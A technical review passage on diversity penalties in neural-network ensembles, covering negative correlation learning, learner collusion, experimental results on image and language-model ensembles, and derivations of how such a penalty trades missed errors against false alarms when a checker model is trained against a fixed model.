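Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure to learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions without learning anything different about the target. They look more diverse, but their average stays the same. Suppose the target is 10 and two members both predict 10, then one moves to 15 and the other to 5. Each member's squared error rises from 0 to 25, and so does the ambiguity, the usual measure of diversity, but the ensemble still predicts 10 and its error is still 0.

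For squared error with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, inflating the diversity term doesn't lower the loss, so the description of the term as a second objective that members can easily inflate is too strong. If two members shift by $s$ in opposite directions from the correct prediction, their average error and their ambiguity are both $s^2$, so the loss is $(1-\lambda)s^2$. A shift of 5 gives a loss of 25 at $\lambda=0$, 2.5 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0 at $\lambda=1$. Joint training, where $\lambda=1$, doesn't reverse the shift either, so members that drift apart early in training can stay apart.

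To look for collusion, they trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression problems, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They expected three signs of it:

- **Exploding diversity.** Diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most values of $\lambda$ and then shot up near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
- **Constant biases.** They subtracted from each member the difference between its mean prediction and the ensemble's. These differences sum to zero, so the ensemble's predictions don't change. In the example above, this would remove all of the ambiguity. In the experiments it typically removed about half of the diversity at $\lambda=1$.
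- **Dependence on the other members.** They dropped a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time. Near $\lambda=1$ the error rose sharply, while at lower values it hardly changed. In the example, dropping either member raises the error from 0 to 25.

The second test is the most convincing because a constant shift can't contain information about individual cases. The half of the diversity that remained could be real, or it could be collusion that varies from case to case. The third test is weaker because members that had usefully specialized in different parts of a problem would also depend on one another.

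Another form of the loss explains why diversity rises so suddenly. Suppose each member trains with ordinary squared error, but on a target shifted to compensate for the ensemble's error, $t-\alpha(\bar f-t)$. The average loss is

$$\frac1M\sum_i\big[(f_i-\bar f)+(1+\alpha)(\bar f-t)\big]^2=\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2+(1+\alpha)^2(\bar f-t)^2,$$

because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. Dividing by $(1+\alpha)^2$ gives the NCL loss with $\lambda=1-1/(1+\alpha)^2$. If the ensemble's prediction is 1 too high, $\lambda=0.75$ corresponds to every member aiming 1 too low. At $\lambda=0.99$ they aim 9 too low, and the shift grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

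Collusion does not always reduce accuracy. On one of the four problems, predicting the performance of Facebook posts, diversity rose sharply but the ensemble's test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single input carried almost all the useful information in this problem, so real diversity would not have improved the predictions.

Their evidence of harm comes from image classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the ensemble's test loss minus its training loss. The gap levelled off under independent training but grew much larger under joint training. The jointly trained ensembles also reduced their training loss more slowly, and their diversity on the training data rose early, before the members' own errors fell.

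This fits their explanation, in which the ensemble learns a single prediction and its members only appear to differ, so they have no separate errors to cancel on new data. It would also fit ordinary overfitting by one large network, which Chen and Yao had tried to reduce with regularisation. The tests for collusion used regression, while the gap was found in classification, so a link between collusion and the gap is plausible but not proven.

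One attempted fix was to leave out random members at each training step, so that the members' shifts would no longer reliably cancel out. This reduced diversity, but each member also learned from less data and became weaker, which removed the benefit.

### The limit at λ = 1

The formula $(1-\lambda)s^2$ also shows what goes wrong above 1. At $\lambda=1.1$ the loss is $-0.1s^2$, so it falls forever as the two members move apart, while the ensemble's prediction stays the same. But the curvature argument of Brown and colleagues gave a limit of $M/(M-1)$, which is 2 for two members. The difference is in how many members move. Starting from two correct members:

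| Change | Average member error | Ambiguity | Loss | Loss at $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member moves by $s$ | $s^2/2$ | $s^2/4$ | $(1/2-\lambda/4)s^2$ | $0.125s^2$ |
| Both move by $s$ in opposite directions | $s^2$ | $s^2$ | $(1-\lambda)s^2$ | $-0.5s^2$ |

The loss in the first row rises for any $\lambda$ below 2, the older limit, while the loss in the second row rises only for $\lambda$ below 1. The relevant limit is 1 because training moves all the members.

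Webb and colleagues calculated the curvature in every direction. For squared error, with the usual factor of one half, the curvature is $1/M$ when all the members move together and $(1-\lambda)/M$ when they move apart without changing their average. The ratio is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 10 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 100 at $\lambda=0.99$. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, so near $\lambda=1$ it corrects disagreement very slowly.

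Jeffares and colleagues proved that the limit of 1 on $\lambda$ applies to any continuous loss that can grow without bound, including the cross-entropy of averaged probabilities. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.9, so the objective is 0.105 for any $\lambda$. If the second member's probability falls to one in a million, its loss rises to 13.8, but the ensemble still gives the true class a probability of 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. At $\lambda=1.2$ the objective therefore improves from 0.105 to -0.43, and it would improve further if the second member got even worse.

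### One member dominating

Webb and colleagues saw joint training fail in a different way when they trained ensembles of DenseNets on CIFAR-100, averaging the members' logits. At $\lambda=1$, one member became accurate while all the others performed poorly, even on the training data. The member with the lowest error after three passes through the data always came to dominate, so practitioners can spot the problem early.

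Averaging logits allows one member to determine the ensemble's prediction. Suppose the average logit of four members must be 3 higher for the true class than for its closest rival. One member can achieve this alone with a difference of 12 while the other three have a difference of 0. The ensemble's residual is then small, and since every member trains on that residual at $\lambda=1$, the other three have almost nothing left to learn from. The experiments fit this account. In a jointly trained ensemble of ten convolutional networks, only one had developed strong filters in its first layer.

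Jeffares and colleagues consider dominance a symptom of collusion. The two patterns look different, since idle members aren't balancing one another's errors, but both arise because the loss at $\lambda=1$ doesn't measure how good the members are individually.

Even a small weight on the members' own losses can help an ensemble tolerate missing members. Webb and colleagues trained 256 tiny networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. At $\lambda=0.99$ the ensemble was as accurate as under joint training. It kept its accuracy when they dropped more than half of the members, whereas the jointly trained ensemble got much worse when members were missing.

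### The size of the members

Those tiny networks, with four hidden units each, also benefited most from the penalty in that paper. The ensemble misclassified 16.3% of the test pictures when its members were trained independently and 10.3% when they were trained with $\lambda=0.95$. A single large network with the same total number of weights misclassified 10.2%. The choice of $\lambda$ made less difference as the members grew.

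For the much larger DenseNets, a high penalty weight was harmful. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-100 test images that each ensemble misclassified.

| $\lambda$ | 16 members, 64 layers each | 8 members, 82 layers each | 4 members, 100 layers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

Only the smallest DenseNets gained from a penalty, and only at $\lambda=0.5$. The number of members in this table changes along with their size, so the two effects can't be separated. Another experiment isolated the effect of size by using 16 convolutional networks throughout and varying them from 70,000 to 1.2 million weights each. The best $\lambda$ was near 1 for the simplest networks and fell steadily as they grew. These results extend the 2005 finding that NCL's advantage shrinks as members become more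 complex, and show that NCL reduces accuracy when members are large enough.

### A study of nearly 600 classification ensembles

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether this pattern depends on the particular penalty. They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Most had four members, either small networks (LeNet and ResNet 8) or large ones (such as ResNet 18, VGG and DenseNet). Every ensemble averaged its members' class probabilities.

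They used four terms to encourage or discourage diversity:

- the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the true class;
- the divergence between each member's probabilities and the average of the others';
- the divergence among all the members' probabilities at once;
- the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, which is the diversity term of generalised NCL.

The results were similar for all four:

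| Change to training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging diversity | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in 29% |
| Discouraging diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles, unchanged in 40%, better in 4% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

These percentages pool weak and strong settings, so they don't measure how well a carefully tuned penalty would do. "Harmless" in the last cell is also only approximate, since discouraging diversity made about a quarter of the large-network ensembles worse.

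On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% accuracy with standard training. Encouraging diversity reduced this to 71.1% at the equivalent of $\lambda=0.5$ and 70.2% at the equivalent of $\lambda=0.9$. Slightly discouraging diversity gave 71.4%. The 1.3-point drop at 0.9 is far smaller than the 5.4-point drop that Jeffares and colleagues measured at $\lambda=1$ with five ResNet-18s. The set-ups differ, but we would expect this gap if most of the damage occurs close to joint training.

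Abe and colleagues explain the harm by looking at which predictions change. Large classifiers are right and confident on most inputs, and a penalty can't be restricted in advance to the test predictions that will be wrong. They found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which a penalty had created the most disagreement.

When ensemble members already give an image's true class a probability near 1, disagreement raises the loss substantially because a probability can't exceed 1. If two members both give the true class 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.010. If one drops to 0.79, the other can rise by at most 0.01 to compensate, so the loss is at least 0.111. In regression, one member can overshoot by as much as another undershoots, so the average stays correct.

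If this explanation is right, encouraging diversity should harm large networks less in regression, and also in classification when training discourages extreme confidence. Both predictions held. Encouraging diversity could improve large regression ensembles, and it did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which replaces the targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme values. The explanation doesn't cover why discouraging diversity is so often harmless. The researchers suggest that it may reduce variance, as using a larger network does, but they did not test this.

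Combining different network designs can also create diversity without a diversity penalty. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four networks with similar individual performance. At a given level of member performance, ensembles of mixed designs were slightly better than ensembles of one design. Using stronger members helped far more, although their predictions were more similar. For decision trees, by contrast, the best ensembles were the most diverse.

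### Theoretical arguments for diversity

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, make a theoretical case for diversity penalties. They use PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit a model's error on new data and hold with high probability over the choice of training set. In outline, their bound is

$$\text{expected ensemble loss}\le\alpha\,\big(\text{average training loss}-\text{training diversity}+\text{complexity}\big).$$

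The complexity term grows as the ensemble moves further from a choice made before seeing the data, and it shrinks as the number of examples increases. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for squared error and cross-entropy, and 4 for 0/1 loss.

For squared error, the average training loss minus the training diversity equals the ensemble's training loss. If the other terms stay the same, greater training diversity therefore lowers the bound only by improving the ensemble's fit to the training data. Minimising the bound amounts to joint training with a regulariser, much like the regularised NCL of Chen and Yao.

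For cross-entropy, the diversity term is the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class, divided by twice the square of the largest probability. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97, the term is 0.0097. Subtracting it from the average loss of 0.194 gives 0.184, close to the ensemble's actual loss of 0.180. The bound for 0/1 loss is much looser. If the members are wrong in 10% of cases on average and the diversity is 0.05, it guarantees only an error below 20%, even with no complexity term.

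Ortega and colleagues also trained ensembles of four networks by minimising the bound. With small networks (one with 50 hidden units predicting wine quality, and LeNet5 on CIFAR), these ensembles were more diverse and had lower test error than independently trained ones. With the larger ResNet20, diversity rose little and the ensembles performed about the same or worse.

Their proof that diversity can't exceed the members' average loss accounts for this difference. Networks that fit nearly all their training data have a training loss close to zero, so they have almost no diversity on that data for the penalty to increase. Independently trained networks can still disagree on new data, because different random starts lead to different functions that fit the training set equally well. A penalty computed on the training set has little effect on that disagreement.

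### Self-Error Adjustment

A more recent method reports consistent gains over NCL. Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, trains each member on

$$e_i=r_i^2+2k\,r_i\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,$$

where $k$ sets the weight of the second term. He tested it against NCL on nine regression and six classification problems, using ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 small networks. The root mean squared error was 5% to 17% lower than NCL's in regression, and accuracy was 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points higher in classification.

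Apart from a factor of 2, the loss is the parallel form of Rosen's penalty that Liu and Yao had tried in the 1990s. If we treat the other members' predictions as constants, as Zou does in his derivation, half its gradient is therefore the NCL gradient at

$$\lambda=\frac{kM}{1+k(M-1)},$$

multiplied by $1+k(M-1)$. With ten members, the two scales compare as follows:

| $k$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Step size relative to NCL |
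|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 19 |

Zou attributes part of the gain to this change of scale. Diversity varies more evenly with $k$ than with $\lambda$, so a search in equal steps is less likely to miss the best setting. This explanation is reasonable because most of NCL's effect occurs near $\lambda=1$. He also searched a wider range of $k$, testing 21 values from 0 to 2, compared with 11 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

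The larger steps are another possible reason. If both methods used the same learning rate, his networks would have taken steps up to 39 times as large in the ensembles of 20. An experiment that matched the step sizes and the number of settings would show whether anything else is involved. The results don't conflict with those for large networks, because all the data sets had fewer than 10,000 examples and he leaves larger data sets and models to future work.

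He also derived a new upper limit for NCL, $\lambda<(2M-1)/(2M-2)$, by requiring that training reduce the ensemble's error. For five members the limit is 1.125, which lies between the older limit of 1.25 and the limit of 1 that applies when all members move. In his experiments, NCL's performance collapsed at a $\lambda$ closer to 1.125 than to 1.25. A loss without a minimum can still give a usable ensemble if training stops before the members drift far.

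### Language-model ensembles

People who build ensembles of language models more often choose among existing models than train new ones with a diversity penalty. They then need to know whether diversity still helps when the models are equally capable.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested majority voting with 30 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the 4,060 possible groups of three. This rose to 19% when Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. In every group, another member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but voting seldom produced a net gain.

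In the raw data, groups that disagreed more gained less from voting, with a rank correlation of -0.67. This is mostly because weaker models disagree more. The best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy together accounted for 92% of the variation in disagreement. After Kim controlled for both, the correlation between disagreement and the gain from voting became +0.29, and the correlation between the gain and the share of questions on which both members of a pair fail was -0.43.

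These two results are closely related, because for any pair of models

$$1-\text{average accuracy}=\text{share both get wrong}+\tfrac12\,\text{share only one gets wrong}.$$

At a fixed accuracy, two models share fewer failures when there are more questions that only one of them gets right. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time might both fail on 10% of questions, with only one right on another 20%, or both fail on 5%, with only one right on another 30%. The link between shared failures and gains from voting had the same sign under all of Kim's statistical controls, but it was weak on hard questions, where an ensemble would be most useful.

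*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for diversity in forecasting. The study combined probability forecasts from five models on 113 questions about future events. The best combination of five forecasts per question used two from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two made similar forecasts and could replace each other.

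The models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so differences in capability could hardly hide the effect of diversity. Averaging probabilities also uses more information than voting. However, Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best team and to measure its score, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact differences.

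The measured benefit of diversity can also depend on the baseline. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tests a language model that reads candidate answers from other models and writes a final answer. On MultiHopRAG, a set of questions that require combining several documents, accuracy was 9.3 percentage points higher with two candidates from different models than with one candidate shown twice. But it was only 1.0 point higher than with one candidate shown once, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent benefit of diversity arose because repeating an answer made the final model less accurate.

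In the same study, Kim replaced the candidate models with stronger ones on another set of questions. Accuracy with three candidates rose from 41.5% to 62.0%, while the final model scored 46.5% without candidates. As with the image classifiers, better members improved accuracy far more than added variety did.

### Measured costs and gains

The changes below are relative to independent training, except for Self-Error Adjustment, which is compared with NCL. Most of the papers show the members' own accuracy only in graphs or not at all, so the third column gives at most the direction of change, and six of its ten entries give no direction.

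| Method and networks | Source | Change in member accuracy | Change in ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, eight designs on ImageNet | Jeffares and colleagues | Falls (measured for ResNet-18) | -4.2 to -13.6 points |
| Joint training, DenseNets on CIFAR-100 | Webb and colleagues | Falls for all but one member | -4.3 to -5.8 points |
| $\lambda=0.5$, 16 smallest DenseNets | Webb and colleagues | No number given | +1.5 points |
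| $\lambda=0.95$, 256 tiny networks | Webb and colleagues | No number given | +6.0 points |
| Equivalent of $\lambda=0.9$, three ResNet 18s on ImageNet | Abe and colleagues | No number given | -1.3 points |
| Four diversity penalties, small networks | Abe and colleagues | Cost usually smaller than the gain from diversity | Better in 73% of ensembles |
| Four diversity penalties, large networks | Abe and colleagues | Cost usually larger than the gain from diversity | Worse in 61% of ensembles |
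| PAC-Bayesian objective, small networks | Ortega and colleagues | No number given | Better |
| PAC-Bayesian objective, ResNet20 | Ortega and colleagues | No number given | Similar or worse |
| Self-Error Adjustment, small networks | Zou | Not reported | +1.5 to +2.3 points; regression error 5% to 17% lower |

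## What the penalty does when one of the two models is fixed

NCL normally trains all the members of an ensemble at once, but a checker is trained after its partner has finished. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) does almost the same thing, training language models one after another and rewarding each new one for differing from the average of itself and one earlier model, which no longer changes. This amounts to NCL with two members, one of them fixed.

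The derivations below are our own, not published results. They start from the gradients of NCL and of Rosen's penalty and from elementary probability.

### The checker's altered target

Let the fixed model have residual $r_1$ and the checker $r_2$. Their average has residual $(r_1+r_2)/2$, so the checker's distance from the average is $(r_2-r_1)/2$. The NCL gradient for the checker becomes

$$r_2-\lambda\,\frac{r_2-r_1}{2}=\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)r_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,r_1.$$

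A checker flexible enough to fit any target will train until this is zero on every example, which happens at

$$r_2=-\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\,r_1.$$

If the fixed model's error is $r_1$, the trained model's error $r_2$ settles at 0 when $\lambda=0$, $-r_1/3$ when $\lambda=0.5$ and $-r_1$ when $\lambda=1$. For example, if the true value is 20 and the fixed model predicts 26, the trained model would predict 20, 18 and 14 respectively. With Rosen's penalty, it would settle at $r_2=-\lambda r_1$, so it would predict 17 at $\lambda=0.5$.

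| $\lambda$ | Checker with NCL | Average with NCL | Checker with Rosen's penalty | Average with Rosen's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 22 | 17 | 21.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 21 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 20 |

As $\lambda$ rises, the average of the two models becomes more accurate and the checker becomes less accurate. At $\lambda=1$ the average is exactly right, but the checker's error is as large as the fixed model's.

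Two flexible networks that train together at any $\lambda$ below 1 can both reach the true values on the training data. If one model is fixed, its error never shrinks, so the model still being trained has to keep an error of its own to balance it. Making that model more flexible doesn't help, because it only fits the wrong target more closely.

The limit on $\lambda$ is also different. Brown and colleagues derived a limit of 2 for two members, which is exact here because only one model changes. A stable solution can still be inaccurate. At $\lambda=4/3$, the checker predicts 8 and the average is 17, which is as wrong as the average without any penalty.

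Where the fixed model is right, $r_1=0$ and the checker's target stays correct. The gradient is then $(1-\lambda/2)\,r_2$, so the pull towards that target is weaker, by half at $\lambda=1$. The factor is the same on every example, so it doesn't change which examples matter most, but it does increase the relative effect of any term the penalty doesn't scale. Weight decay, for instance, has twice the relative effect at $\lambda=1$ that it would have without the penalty. Rosen's penalty doesn't weaken the pull.

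We can also write the checker's target under NCL as $(2t-\lambda f_1)/(2-\lambda)$, which multiplies any noise in the label $t$ by $2/(2-\lambda)$. The noise variance rises by a factor of about 1.8 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 4 at $\lambda=1$, so the checker's target is harder to learn as well as wrong.

If the fixed model fits its own training examples almost perfectly, $r_1$ is close to zero on them, which leaves almost no error for the penalty to act on. The checker therefore needs labelled examples on which the fixed model still makes mistakes, and these usually come from outside the fixed model's training set.

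### A worse second opinion can improve a combination

A better average is a gain if someone uses it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a case of this kind in which the fixed partner is a person making forecasts. The person can consult an AI model but doesn't know how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder ask when the person can be sure of gaining from the model.

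Their rule starts with the person's forecast. It then adds a small multiple of whatever part of the model's prediction couldn't have been predicted from that forecast. Suppose the covariance between the model's prediction and the truth is at least $\delta$, and the covariance between the two forecasters' errors is at most $\gamma$. For squared error, a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when

$$\gamma<\delta\times\text{(share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)}.$$

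If a quarter of that variance is error and $\delta$ is 0.4, then $\gamma$ must be below 0.1. The condition always holds when the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A person who knew exactly how the model's predictions related to the truth could gain from nearly any new information, even if the errors were positively correlated. Negative correlation is therefore most valuable when the quality of the second opinion is unknown.

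Byun and Wilder then tried to produce negatively correlated errors by changing the prompts they gave to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. This worked for only one combination of prompt and task, a request for contrarian reasoning about the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between the model's errors and those of human forecasters fell from 0.216 to -0.338. The model's mean squared error rose by 23%, from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The calibrated human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation began at 0.963 and no prompt reduced it below 0.498.

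In the successful case, as in the table above, the second forecaster got worse and the combined forecast got better. This helps only because the method combines the forecasts. If the second model is used as a checker instead, the user still receives the fixed model's 26, and the penalty only makes the checker less accurate, moving it from the correct 20 to 18.

The penalty multiplies every gap between the two predictions by the same factor, $2/(2-\lambda)$. In this example, the gap grows from 6 without the penalty to 8 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 12 at $\lambda=1$. An alarm that sounds when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore catch smaller errors, but lowering the threshold has the same effect and is much simpler. At $\lambda=1$, an alarm set to a gap of 4 sounds on exactly the same inputs as an alarm set to 2 with no penalty.

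The same is true of some checkers that can't match the truth. One example is a checker whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, trained by least squares with a unique best fit. If some choice of weights would reproduce the fixed model's outputs, the penalty again multiplies every gap by $2/(2-\lambda)$, including those on new inputs. Such a checker can raise different alarms only if the fixed model computes something the checker can't represent.

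### Checkers that can't avoid every error

A penalty doesn't help a checker that can learn the truth. Most checkers can't, because they are too small, have too little data or lack some of the relevant information, so they will make some errors. Ordinary training treats these errors as equally bad wherever they fall, but an error that the checker shares with the fixed model can hide a mistake, while an error anywhere else causes a false alarm. A penalty could still help these checkers by changing which errors they make.

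Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested a similar idea with recorded human answers, so their human partner was fixed as well. For each case, their system either answers itself or asks a person, which adds to the team's loss. The usual approach is to train a model to be as accurate as possible and then learn when to ask. Wilder and colleagues instead trained the model and the rule for when to ask together, using the team's loss. If the system is likely to ask the person about a case, the model's own answer hardly affects that loss, so training can focus on other cases.

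One task was to use images of tissue to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the images. Joint training reduced the model's error rate in that group from 29% to zero, but increased it in another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. The total loss fell by only 2%, and only 127 images had pathologists' answers, so the result is stronger evidence that joint training can change where the model makes errors than that this change brings a large benefit.

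The other task was to sort images of galaxies into five classes, and the gains there depended heavily on model size. With one of the two methods, joint training reduced the loss by an average of 39% for one-layer models and about 9% for two-layer models. This fits the idea that a weak model benefits more from training that influences which errors it makes, and it resembles the finding that NCL helps small networks most. Joint training was also more useful when some errors counted more than others. On the cancer images, some two-layer models did equally well with and without it until Wilder and colleagues doubled the weight given to a missed cancer. Joint training then reduced the loss by up to 10%.

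In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) theoretically analyse such teams, in which a predictor can hand a case to an expert. They too argue for training the predictor to cover the expert's weaknesses instead of minimising its average error.

A checker has a harder task than the models in these teams. The cancer model didn't have to be right about images that the pathologists found easy, because the system could send those images to a pathologist. A checker judges every output, so every error it makes on the fixed model's easy cases is a false alarm.

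### Missed errors and false alarms

To see how much this costs, suppose that every question has two possible answers and that an alarm sounds whenever the checker's answer differs from the fixed model's. The fixed model is wrong with probability $p_1$ and the checker with probability $p_2$. The probability that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

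where $\rho$ is the error correlation and the second term is the covariance of the errors, counting each answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. With only two answers, two wrong models must agree, so this is also the rate of missed errors. The rate of false alarms is $p_2-P(\text{both wrong})$. Both rates are shares of all cases.

Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is $0.5\times0.09=0.045$, so missed errors make up $0.01+0.045=5.5\%$ of cases and false alarms make up 4.5%. If a penalty removes the correlation but doubles the checker's error rate to 20%, missed errors fall to 2% and false alarms rise to 18%.

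The penalty has avoided 3.5 missed errors per 100 cases at the price of 13.5 additional false alarms. It therefore pays only if a missed error costs more than $13.5/3.5$, or about 3.9, false alarms. In general the break-even cost is

$$1+\frac{\text{increase in the checker's error rate}}{\text{reduction in missed errors}}.$$

The table shows how quickly the checker loses accuracy as the penalty removes the correlation. The first row is the checker without a penalty.

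| Checker's error rate | Error correlation | Missed errors | False alarms | Break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | – |
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 1.0 |
| 12% | 0 | 1.2% | 10.8% | 1.5 |
| 15% | 0 | 1.5% | 13.5% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 0 | 3.0% | 27.0% | 9.0 |

Even in the second row, if the checker's error rate stays the same, the penalty adds one false alarm for every missed error it avoids. At a checker error rate of 55%, the penalty would no longer avoid any missed errors.

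Whether a break-even cost of 3.9 is high depends on the use. If a false alarm takes up a few seconds and a missed error causes an accident, 3.9 is very low. If a person has to spend an hour on each alarm, the number of alarms may matter more. In the example, alarms rise from 9% to 26% of cases, and the share that are correct falls from 50% to 31%.

Pushing the correlation below zero adds little. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the lowest possible error correlation is about -0.11, where the models are never wrong together. Compared with the uncorrelated case, missed errors fall from 1% to zero, while false alarms rise from 9% to 10%.

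When errors are rare, even a slight positive correlation makes two models much more likely to fail together. The same arithmetic applies to safety systems built from two separately written programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that one can't assume such programs fail independently, and that the actual dependence is hard to measure. They report that the British nuclear regulator accepted a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor. Two independent programs with that failure probability would fail together once in a million demands. With an error correlation of only 0.01, they would fail together about 11 times as often.

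Negative covariance would make the pair more reliable than two independent programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* discusses this possibility but predicts that the covariance usually won't be negative.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the checker can catch an error even when it is wrong itself, because the two models may give different wrong answers and their disagreement reveals the error. If the first pair in the table chose the same wrong answer in only half of the cases where both were wrong, missed errors would fall from 5.5% to 2.75%, with no more false alarms. A penalty that moved the checker from the fixed model's wrong answer to a different wrong answer would therefore be useful, even though it would not make the checker more accurate. Such a penalty may help with language models, since those tested on Colombian law mostly chose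 the same wrong option when they failed.

### What the penalty should compare

So far the penalty has compared the two models' outputs. It could also compare outputs only among cases with the same true label, or look only at errors. Wood and colleagues describe a similar classification by Ludmila Kuncheva, which divides diversity measures into those based on the classifiers alone, those that also use the combination rule, and those that use the true label as well. For a checker, the three versions of the penalty differ mainly in what happens when the fixed model is right.

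| What the penalty compares | Labels the penalty needs | Effect where the fixed model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | None | Rewards a false alarm as much as a caught error |
| Outputs given the true label | The true label of every example | Rewards a false alarm, but much less than a caught error |
| Errors only | Whether each model's output is wrong | Gives no reward for disagreement |

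The labels in the table are those that the penalty itself needs. The checker's ordinary loss needs labels in every case.

The first case uses raw outputs, again with two possible answers. The training loss adds 1 for each wrong answer the checker gives and subtracts a bonus $b$ whenever the checker disagrees with the fixed model.

| | Charge if the checker is right | Charge if the checker is wrong | Difference |
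|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model right | 0 | $1-b$ | $1-b$ |
| Fixed model wrong | $-b$ | 1 | $1+b$ |

With the bonus, a missed error counts $(1+b)/(1-b)$ times as much as a false alarm, or three times as much at $b=0.5$. When $b$ is above 0.59, this ratio exceeds the break-even value of 3.9, and the uncorrelated checker with a 20% error rate would have a lower training loss than the original one. If $b$ is greater than 1, the checker minimizes its loss by disagreeing with everything.

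On labelled examples, a reward for raw disagreement can be useful because the ordinary loss penalizes the checker for disagreeing with a correct answer. Without labels, only the reward is left, and it is the same for a false alarm as for a caught error. In 1,000 cases, the original pair agree on 910, and they are both right on 855 of these and both wrong on 55. A penalty that broke up some of these agreements at random would cause about 16 false alarms for each error it caught. It can't pick out the 55 from the two models' outputs alone because the benefit of disagreeing depends on the right answer, as does the gain from voting under 0/1 loss.

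Good models also have strongly correlated outputs because they are usually right. Suppose the two classes are equally common and two models are each wrong on 10% of cases, independently and equally often on each class. They agree on 82% of cases, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.64 even though their errors are uncorrelated. A penalty that reduced the output correlation to zero would make the models disagree on half of all cases. Since the fixed model is wrong on only 10%, at least 40% of all cases would be false alarms, in which the models disagree but the fixed model is right.

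Comparing the models' outputs within each class removes this problem. The two models above have uncorrelated outputs among cases of one class, so there is no correlation to penalize. The condition that Byun and Wilder derive also concerns the covariance of two predictions given the true label. Computing the penalty this way requires the true label of each example and enough examples of each class to estimate the covariance.

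With two possible answers, the covariance within a class is the average of $(e_1-p_1)\,e_2$, where $e_1$ is 1 when the fixed model is wrong and 0 when it's right, $e_2$ is the same for the checker, and $p_1$ is the fixed model's error rate in that class. If $p_1$ is 10%, the factor $e_1-p_1$ is 0.9 where the fixed model is wrong and -0.1 where it's right. Correcting a shared error therefore lowers the covariance nine times as much as adding an error where the fixed model is right. But the fixed model is right nine times as often as it's wrong, so errors that the checker adds at random don't reduce the penalty on average.

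If the outputs are probabilities, the comparison also includes differences that don't affect the alarm. Two models that give the true class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 are both right, but a penalty could still push those probabilities apart. Yunis tried a version of NCL that uses the label, comparing only the probabilities of the correct word, but it also rewards these differences.

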